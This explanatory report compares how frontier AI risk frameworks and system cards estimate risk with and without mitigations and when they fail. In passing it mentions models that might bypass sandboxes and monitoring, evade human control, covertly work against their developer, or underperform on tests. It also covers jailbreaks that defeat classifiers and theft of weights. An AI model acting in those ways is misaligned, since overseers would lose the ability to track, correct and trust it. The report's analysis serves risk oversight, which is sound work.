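# Reporting AI model risk without mitigations, with mitigations, and when mitigations fail

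## Risk without mitigations, with them, and when they fail

A frontier AI risk assessment describes the severe harm that a highly capable ("frontier") AI model could cause and what could prevent it. Developers mostly write these assessments about their own models, following frameworks they also wrote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the best-known early frameworks. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish theirs at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

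The harms in question are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three areas of risk recur. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It might carry out cyberattacks or make human attackers much faster. It might also escape its developer's control, for instance by copying itself to other machines or by speeding up AI research beyond what people can oversee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, organises its guidance on mitigations around much the same areas.

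Developers use risk assessments to decide whether to release a model and to whom, whether to continue training it, how heavily to guard it, and whether their own staff may use it. Release is the most visible of these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know least about staff use, even though companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

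### One model, three estimates

Suppose a developer has trained a model on enough microbiology that it can guide a person with an undergraduate's background towards a known pathogen. The developer sells access to the model over the internet. It has trained the model to refuse requests for such guidance and added a classifier, a separate model that checks questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

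The *unmitigated risk* is the harm expected if the model answered everyone, with no refusals and no classifier. The estimate is hypothetical because nobody plans to release the model in that state, but the developer can test a version without refusal training to see how much it helps with harmful tasks.

The *residual risk* is the harm expected when the refusal training and the classifier both work as designed. Even then, the classifier lets some dangerous requests through, because a setting strict enough to catch them all would also block honest biologists. This estimate should include the misses that the developer measured and accepted.

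The *failure-case risk* is the harm to expect while a named mitigation is not working. If the classifier's server goes down, traffic passes unscreened, but the model still refuses most dangerous requests, so the risk is above the residual level and below the unmitigated one. If a thief copies the model, the copy lacks the classifier, which ran on the developer's servers, and the thief can train away the refusals. The copy is then close to the unmitigated model. Each failure an assessor chooses to name therefore has its own risk estimate, which can fall anywhere between the residual risk and the unmitigated risk.

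A reader who has only the residual risk estimate cannot tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or is a dangerous model behind a good classifier. If the classifier failed, the risk would rise greatly in the second case but stay the same in the first.

### Two meanings of "residual risk"

The vocabulary comes from general risk management, where "residual risk" was ambiguous before AI developers took it up. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft product safety standards (usually called Guide 51), defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has implemented measures to reduce it. But a measure can be implemented and still not work, like an installed smoke alarm with a dead battery. *Safety aspects* puts safe design ahead of guards and protective devices because, in its drafters'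 experience, even well-designed guards can fail or people can violate them.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. It calls mitigations "controls", and a note to the definition similarly warns that they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The earlier edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), adds that residual risk can include unidentified risk. None of these definitions specifies whether residual risk includes the risk during periods when a mitigation is down.

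A developer who writes that the residual risk is low could mean that it is low if every mitigation works, or that it is low on average over working and failed states, each weighted by its probability. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, includes an oil and gas definition under which residual risk is what remains once the controls are "fully implemented", which sounds like the case where every mitigation works. The methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes lean towards the average, because they account for how consistently safeguards perform across different inputs, how much effort it takes to get round them, and how many adversaries experts think would make that effort.

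The drilling glossary also includes a 2010 entry from the US Department of Homeland Security that treats "unmitigated risk" as a synonym for residual risk, nearly the opposite of how AI developers use the term. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user's. The same distinction arises when a company builds someone else's model into its own product and adds filters.

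The difference between the all-working figure and the average matters most when failures are rare and very bad. The all-working figure can then be tiny, while almost all of the average comes from the few hours when the classifier is off. A reader who takes the all-working figure for the whole risk overlooks the risk from failures, and an assessor who adds a failure case to an averaged figure counts the failure twice. Small, steady harm and rare, severe harm can also produce the same average but need quite different fixes, so the average alone isn't enough to choose between them. A report therefore has to say which figure it means. It can use *residual risk* for the risk when the mitigations work as designed, and *averaged risk* for the weighted average over working and failed states.

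### What the mitigations protect against

In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of declining dangerous requests and rewards it for doing the same. This guards against ordinary users who ask for dangerous help directly. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, the training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Hostile prompts therefore sometimes get past it, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

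Classifiers can block dangerous requests that refusal training lets through, but a classifier that catches more of them also tends to block a larger number of harmless requests.

Account monitoring works over a longer period. The developer keeps logs, automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags and can close an account or, in severe cases, call the police. Monitoring is meant to catch persistent misusers whose individual requests look innocent, because reviewing past logs can reveal patterns that real-time screening misses. It does little about harmful answers a user has already received.

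Access limits determine who can use the model or a given version of it. A developer might check identities, release a model to a few partners before the public, or give vetted medical researchers a version that refuses fewer requests. The last option adds a risk, because anyone who takes over a vetted researcher's account can use that version too.

Weight security protects the other mitigations more than it blocks any one harm. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Classifiers, monitoring and access limits run on the developer's systems, so they don't apply when someone runs a copy elsewhere.

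Containment is meant to keep the possible damage small even if other safeguards fail. A contained model runs in an isolated environment with limited network access and restricted files, and it may need a person's approval before it executes code. But a capable enough model could threaten the containment itself, as well as the monitoring of internal use. OpenAI considered a model that has strong hacking skills and can act for long stretches without direction. If such a model could bypass the sandbox and the monitoring, the company might lose its ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

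Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues liken this to the safe design that Guide 51 ranks first, but leave open how reliably it reduces risk in practice. One clear advantage of filtering is that someone who steals the model cannot switch it off, though they may be able to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering also makes "no mitigations" harder to define. There may be no unfiltered version of the model to test, so an assessor has to state whether the unmitigated estimate describes a model trained with or without filtering.

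### Five ways a mitigation stops working

The classifier in the example could fail in any of these ways.

| Kind of failure | What happens to the classifier | What ends the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate bypass | It runs, but someone has found a way to get dangerous requests past it | The developer notices and repairs the gap |
| Outage | It stops running, and requests go through unscreened | The service comes back |
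| Misconfiguration | It runs with the wrong settings, or covers only some of the routes to the model | Someone finds the mistake |
| Complete removal | The model runs elsewhere without it, after a theft or an open release of the weights | Nothing: nobody can recall the copies |
| Gradual loss of effectiveness | It runs unchanged while attackers' methods, or the model behind it, move on | New tests and retraining |

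Outages are the easiest of these failures to notice, and they don't have to reduce safety. Developers can design the model to stop answering whenever its classifier is down, in which case the outage only costs money. A misconfigured classifier is harder to notice because every dashboard may show it running.

Bypasses also affect the estimates differently from outages, because a bypass happens only when someone is trying to get a forbidden answer, whereas an outage happens at a more or less arbitrary time, when probably nobody dangerous is using the model. A classifier can therefore fail for a tiny share of the time, or of traffic, and still miss a large share of dangerous requests.

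Complete removal disables several mitigations at once. If it happens because someone steals the weights, the developer may not know. If the developer publishes the weights deliberately, the mitigations on its own servers do not protect the published copy, so an open model normally runs without them, which would count as a failure for a hosted model.

Any estimate of the risk that remains with mitigations in place can become outdated, because mitigations can gradually lose effectiveness. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can weaken as attackers develop new methods, and that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new model version.

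The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to keep a safety margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit. The margin should allow for, among other things, someone circumventing or deactivating a mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

### OpenAI's before-and-after scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December of that year, was an early attempt to put unmitigated and residual risk side by side. It covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each, a model would get one score before mitigations and another after them, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. For weapons, Low meant help no better than textbooks and search engines offer. Medium meant real help to people who were already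 experts, and High extended that help to anyone with basic training in the field. At Critical, anyone at all could make a known threat with the model's help. (The two top levels also covered new kinds of threat, and Critical included a model that could do the work itself.)

The plan was to run the same tests on different versions of the model. For the score before mitigations, testers would look for the "worst known case" by using base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions given extra training for the particular misuse. This is harsher than just removing the safeguards because it adds an attacker's effort. For the score after mitigations, they would test the protected model, again looking for the worst case they knew how to produce.

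If a model scored High in any category before mitigations, OpenAI would harden its security against theft. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below after mitigations, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below after mitigations. A sample scorecard, with invented results, showed persuasion and autonomy falling from Medium to Low after mitigations.

The scheme had no third column for failed mitigations, but it partly accounted for them. It tied security to the score before mitigations, which makes sense only if a stolen model is assumed to have no mitigations. A bypass that testers discovered would also have raised the score after mitigations. The scheme did not account for outages or wrong settings, and access limits were hard to score. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties might bring its score down to Medium, but a test of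 what the model can do gives the same result whoever has access, so someone would have had to adjust the score by judgement.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the paired scores with two kinds of document (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A Capabilities Report, which succeeds the scorecard, assesses whether a model has crossed a High or Critical capability threshold. A Safeguards Report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Earlier that year, Campos and colleagues had proposed a stricter pairing, in which each measured level of risk requires a minimum measured level of mitigation, and development stops if the developer cannot reach that minimum.

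*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the discarded Low and Medium levels gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were, even if they were perhaps not useful as triggers. The loss is arguably greater for residual risk, because a judgement that safeguards are sufficient has replaced a level that outsiders could compare across models.

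OpenAI put new emphasis on safeguards because it expected its next models to pose greater risks without them. It explained that its tests had so far shown that its most advanced models, even with no safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. A classifier failure would therefore have added little risk of this kind. For a model past the High threshold, the case for release rests on the safeguards.

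## What laws and company frameworks ask developers to report

When a developer relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model, outsiders need to know how much harm those safeguards prevent and what could make them fail. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains detailed requirements on both. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, but under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

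Most of the code's provisions begin "Signatories will", so they are rarely optional for a developer who has signed. The developer can often decide how to comply, because the code requires many details only to be "appropriate". OpenAI and Google also have their own frameworks, which can go further than the law, but the companies can rewrite them.

### The EU code's cycle of assessment

The code applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.

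Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds mitigations and starts again from the first step. It may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users.

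The first round of this cycle would measure unmitigated risk if the model had no mitigations yet, but the developer may already have trained it to refuse. The code's definition of "model" partly addresses this, because it normally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no mitigations. Testers must have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, if one exists. They must also bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, for instance with extra training or better tools.

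The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the EU body that assesses compliance, in a Safety and Security Model Report. This report must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". This should be close to comparing residual risk with unmitigated risk, because testers must have access to the least protected version of the model. It isn't quite the same, since testers can try hard to bring out the abilities of a model that still has a filter in front of it.

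The code is much looser about the form of the estimates. Each one must cover the probability and severity of harm, but the developer can express it as a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", a probability distribution or some other adequate format. A report could therefore comply by rating a model's biological risk "critical" without mitigations and "moderate" with them. The AI Office would learn that the mitigations matter a great deal, but not how much risk a week without the classifier would add or whether another developer's "moderate" meant the same thing.

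### Where mitigation failures enter the EU code

Signatories have to test how well their safety mitigations work, including against people trying to defeat them. The tests must take into account how far the mitigations work as planned, how far someone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the decision to proceed relies on a mitigation, the more thorough its tests need to be. For example, a developer that calls its microbiology model acceptable only because of a classifier has to test that classifier thoroughly, but would have little to test if the model had no dangerous knowledge of microbiology.

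This testing rule covers safety mitigations, such as filters and refusal training. Theft of the weights comes under a separate security commitment, in which the developer names the attackers it means to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to a million euros. The developer then checks its defences through security reviews and simulated attacks. The entire security commitment no longer applies if anyone can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

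When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer has to leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model might become more capable after the assessment, the assessment might be wrong, and the mitigations might be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or require a separate allowance for each kind. A developer could therefore leave a wide margin because its tests might have missed some of the model's abilities, and hardly consider what happens when the classifier fails. But the Model Report has to give details of the margin, so the AI Office can question it.

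The requirement closest to failure-case risk is in the report's section on reasons for proceeding. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the microbiology model, these might include a leak of the weights, a published jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions, or an outage that lets traffic through unscreened.

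But it doesn't have to estimate the harm that would follow from each condition. The statement "The justification would no longer hold if the weights leaked" is enough, even though readers also need to know whether a leak would push the risk slightly past the acceptable limit or to a hundred times that limit. The comparison with the fully elicited model helps readers judge this, because a stolen copy is close to an unmitigated one. It helps much less with partial failures, such as a jailbreak that gets past the classifier but leaves account monitoring in place.

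If one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer has to update its report within a reasonable time. Incidents, near misses and material changes in the model's abilities or use can also trigger an update, and reports on the most capable models must be updated at least every six months, with some exceptions. Tying updates to the listed conditions makes the list more useful than a general warning, but developers may be tempted to keep it short or vague because precise conditions are easier to hold them to.

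After a serious incident, the developer must analyse the root cause, including any mitigation that failed or was bypassed. If, for example, someone has stolen the weights, the developer must make a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It can leave the cause for later reports, but must give a full account within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports could eventually provide the failure rates needed for risk estimates, although they cover only failures that led to serious incidents and any near misses that the developer can connect to those incidents.

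The public will see much less than the AI Office does. The Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The summary has to describe the results and mitigations at a high level, and the developer can leave out anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise account of how a classifier fails would help attackers. But the summary doesn't have to give even a general description of the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

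### OpenAI's answer to the EU and California

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of the EU and of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The company announced the framework on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). Under the Californian law, the framework is OpenAI's account of how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk. OpenAI reports each model's results in a single document that serves as both the Act's Transparency Report and the EU's Model Report. It also publishes details in system cards.

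This framework covers smaller disasters than the company's *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

OpenAI commits here to assessing residual risk and to withholding a model if that risk is too high. It also promises to document why the risks are acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which follows the EU code almost word for word. Promising to document these conditions is weaker than promising to publish them. OpenAI's commitment to update a report whose reasoning has been undermined covers only models subject to the EU Act, which suggests that the company does not think the Californian law requires such updates.

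The framework's one example of a safety margin is that OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this with its forthcoming model Astra in August 2026 because, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model, but it doesn't protect against overestimating a mitigation, which is the part of the EU's margin that bears on failure-case risk. The framework specifies only "appropriate safety margins" for overestimated mitigations.

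The framework also brings back a scale that outsiders could use to compare models. The scale has three tiers each for cyber risk, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and for loss of control. The lowest biological tier covers models that offer little more than a search engine or give minor help to experts, so a report could place a model on the scale even when it is far below a threshold for extra safeguards. But the tiers mainly describe what a model can do, so a model would stay in the same tier whether or not its filter worked.

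Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its *Preparedness Framework* and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The EU code then made it a compulsory subject again. OpenAI still argues that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing the model beforehand. If so, the mitigation whose failure matters most cannot be fully tested before release.

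### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's main internal standard is still the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The capability assessment therefore approximates unmitigated risk, while the judgement about safeguards concerns residual risk. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards.

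OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less clear about how sure the company has to be that a safeguard works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, preferred the new version to the old but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't state any level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters particularly for failure cases. Without a stated level, one team might call a risk sufficiently minimised when it is fairly confident in the classifier, while another might do so only after showing that the refusal training would hold if the classifier failed, and both could claim to have met the same rule.

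OpenAI has since extended its requirements to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

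By November the requirement had become firmer, at least inside the company. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue, and can stop one within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. If Control Room goes down, the models produce no further output, so research halts instead of running unsupervised. An assessor can use the 35-second figure to limit how long a job could continue after someone decides to stop it, but not how long a problem could go unnoticed before then.

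OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out different layers of protection for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. For internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for external use it adds protection against large-scale misuse. An assessor using this account would need a different list of failures for each stage. A sandbox failure might be the worst case during research, but an assessor might learn little from it about the risk from the public, who reach the model through other systems.

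Outside assessors may examine some of these protections. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will conduct two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The assessors could well find failures that the company had not thought of, but this kind of agreement gives outsiders no right to a failure-case estimate.

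### Google's five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which Google DeepMind uses, separates unmitigated from residual risk more explicitly than OpenAI does. Google first identifies a risk and develops scenarios for it. It then assesses the "inherent risk", its term for unmitigated risk, by testing whether the model has the abilities that the scenarios require. After that, it applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable.

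The inherent risk assessment compares a model with two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level marks the point where a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google has set these lower thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might evade human control. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only the higher threshold.

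Google can skip the capability test for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the residual risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. This is a sound way to save effort, as long as the judgement doesn't depend on a mitigation that could fail.

For a model that has reached a threshold, the residual risk assessment "could take into account" a list of factors:

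- how effective the mitigations are
- how likely misuse is, how the model might improve, and the likelihood and consequences of mitigations being circumvented, deactivated or subverted
- how widely Google will release the model
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them
- how often related events have happened, and how severe they were

The second item uses the same three verbs as the EU's safety margin. It improves on the EU's wording in one respect, by including the consequences of a failure as well as its likelihood. An assessor who estimated both for each important mitigation would have an estimate of the failure-case risk. But the word "could" makes the whole list optional, so Google can complete a residual risk assessment under this framework without considering any failures.

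Google's definition of residual risk is as ambiguous as those in the general standards. Its glossary describes the risk that remains after all planned mitigations "have been implemented", but the list of factors suggests an average that includes cases where mitigations fail. At the higher thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, which should make clear which meaning the assessors used.

Google's framework considers background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls adequate against employees misusing a model, and for now it requires no further mitigations for this risk. It requires acceptable deployment mitigations for misuse only before external release, so internal use and further development can go ahead without them. To guard against theft by insiders, the security level that Google recommends at its misuse thresholds may include dedicated insider-risk teams and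 identity checks for people with sensitive access. A failure-case assessment that followed the framework closely would therefore probably include an employee who copies the weights but could miss one who misuses an unprotected version at work.

Google also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker protection, Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase the risk materially. The same reasoning can justify weaker security for the model's weights. This reasoning has some merit, because an attacker who can easily use the rival's model gains little from breaking Google's classifier. But the risk estimate then depends on what another company does. If the rival repaired its safeguards or withdrew its model, a failure of Google's classifier would matter more. Two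 companies could also each cite the other's weak protection as a reason not to improve their own.

The thresholds use a different baseline. Google compares the help a model gives with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's middle biological tier compares it with the tools available in 2021. These fixed baselines prevent a model from appearing harmless just because its competitors are dangerous too. A report can include both comparisons if it presents them separately.

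None of this requires Google to publish its estimates. When a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with governments. That information may include test results and mitigation plans.

### Should capability thresholds decide when to assess mitigations?

Google's framework considers the risk from a model acceptable, and requires no residual risk assessment, if the model has reached no threshold, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise requires safeguards only at the High threshold and above.

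A failed mitigation normally can't push the risk above the unmitigated level, so if a model's unmitigated risk is acceptable, developers don't need to study each way its mitigations could fail. For example, a developer that has shown its model is no use for making a particular pathogen can ignore jailbreaks, outages and theft when assessing the risk from that pathogen. Testing also takes a lot of time. The European Union's code suggests that testers need at least 20 working days for most risks and evaluation methods, and skilled testers' time is better used on dangerous models.

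This argument works only if the unmitigated risk below the threshold is acceptable. One doubt is that tests may miss some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what its models can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more later. A model that scores just below the threshold could therefore already be above it, and its developer would have no estimate of how well the mitigations would hold up. Google tries to guard against this with "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical ones, which prompt a closer look before a model reaches a critical threshold.

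A threshold set at severe harm also excludes smaller attacks by design, however many of them a model might assist. Capability is only one part of risk, which also depends on how many people use the model, what tools it can operate and who wants to misuse it. Two models with the same capability score can pose quite different risks if one has a thousand vetted users and the other is open to everyone. Google in effect conceded that significant risk exists below its critical thresholds when it introduced tracked levels. The new levels cover some of that risk, but a model below them still needs no residual risk assessment.

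Defenders of thresholds could fairly object to requiring full safeguard tests on every model, since any threshold leaves some risk below it and developers can't investigate everything. But that is a poor reason to leave the risk from a model below the threshold out of the report, because the developer has already tested the model's capabilities to place it there. It would take little more work to state how far below the threshold the model came, how uncertain that result is and what mitigations are in place.

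The EU code separates these two questions better than the company frameworks do. Its risk tiers are also based on capabilities, and a developer can use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the developer must estimate and report every systemic risk it has identified, whichever tier the model is in. The more the decision relies on mitigations, the more deeply the developer must test them. This avoids most of the work that a threshold would avoid, but developers still have to report on models with low capability scores. Developers have some room to avoid the work, because they decide which risks to identify beyond the four compulsory ones, and the code reduces some duties for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.

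The table compares the provisions on each estimate and on who receives the results.

| Document | Unmitigated risk | Residual risk | Failure-case risk | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Required, as a comparison with the fully elicited model | Required for every identified systemic risk | Partly required: tests of circumvention, a safety margin and the conditions that would undo the justification, but no estimate for each failure | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
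| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Capability tiers, used "where appropriate and practicable" | Required before deployment | Partly required: OpenAI documents the conditions that would undo the justification | Readers of its Model Reports and system cards |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Required, as a test against the High and Critical thresholds | Required from High before release, and from Critical during development | No stated level of assurance that safeguards will hold | The Safety Advisory Group and company leadership |
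| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Required, as a test against thresholds, except for some low-risk releases | Required only once a model reaches a threshold | Optional: assessors "could" consider the likelihood and consequences of failures | Internal governance bodies; in some cases Google "aims" to inform governments |

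## What published risk reports say

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a system card with a major new model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its models and their mitigations. Readers who want all three risk estimates for one Anthropic model may need both documents. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 described at length what the model could do without safeguards, but left detailed discussion of the residual risk from new biological weapons to a later Risk Report.

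### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model released under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general release. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building frontier AI models, and for attempts to train another model on its answers. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app shows the user a notice. When one triggers for developers who connect their own software to the model, they get a refusal with a reason by default.

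The cyber results come close to a direct comparison of a model with and without a mitigation. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers caught the tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. Readers therefore know roughly what an ordinary user can get from Fable 5 and what an attacker who defeated the classifiers could get. Fable 5's score alone would not have shown how much the result depends on the classifiers. Anthropic considers defeating them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

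This still does not compare residual with unmitigated risk. The tests measure skill, which is only one part of risk. Mythos 5 also has some mitigations, since only vetted partners can use it and it still declines some harmful requests. In its weapons-related trials with human participants, Anthropic generally used a third version, a "helpful-only" model without the training to avoid harm. Anthropic expected this earlier snapshot to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly. The snapshot also showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, so its results may slightly understate the unmitigated risk.

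Fable 5's wide release also adds the risk that a misaligned model could do damage without any user wanting it to. Anthropic had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments, two routes to harm that had not applied to the limited release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The version with more safeguards is thus also used in more places where misalignment could matter.

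Anthropic released another model in two forms in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If it keeps doing so, readers could track the gap between the two forms from one model to the next.

### Biological weapons without the classifiers

Anthropic has one capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

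Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. It rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but not negligible with classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and weight security in place. It gives no equivalent rating for the model without these mitigations. Anthropic says it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold when mitigations already keep the risk low, because the overall conclusion then depends less on the answer. This is reasonable for a release decision, but if the classifiers failed, people would need the threshold assessment that had received less attention.

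For new weapons, the evidence was mixed. In an exercise with a beneficial purpose, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from an imagined pathogen. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only six pairs, no group worked without the model, and the time saved is based on the graders' estimate.

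Other results were less alarming. Five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They also found that the model rarely proposed original approaches and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in practice, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

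It concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but calls this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also says that the model without mitigations could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With mitigations, it rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

This "low" appears to be an averaged risk, because Anthropic considers a failure of its protections in the same passage. It writes that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not believe that such states are prioritising this, or that the risk of such access is higher than for other models on the market. The rating therefore depends partly on those states'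 priorities, which Anthropic cannot control and may not know. A separate estimate for theft would show how far the risk would rise if those priorities changed.

### The misalignment rating rises from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic had already reported an increase in April, when it assessed Mythos Preview and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The June card for Mythos 5 kept the very low rating, although its summary mistakenly called the risk "low" until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June.

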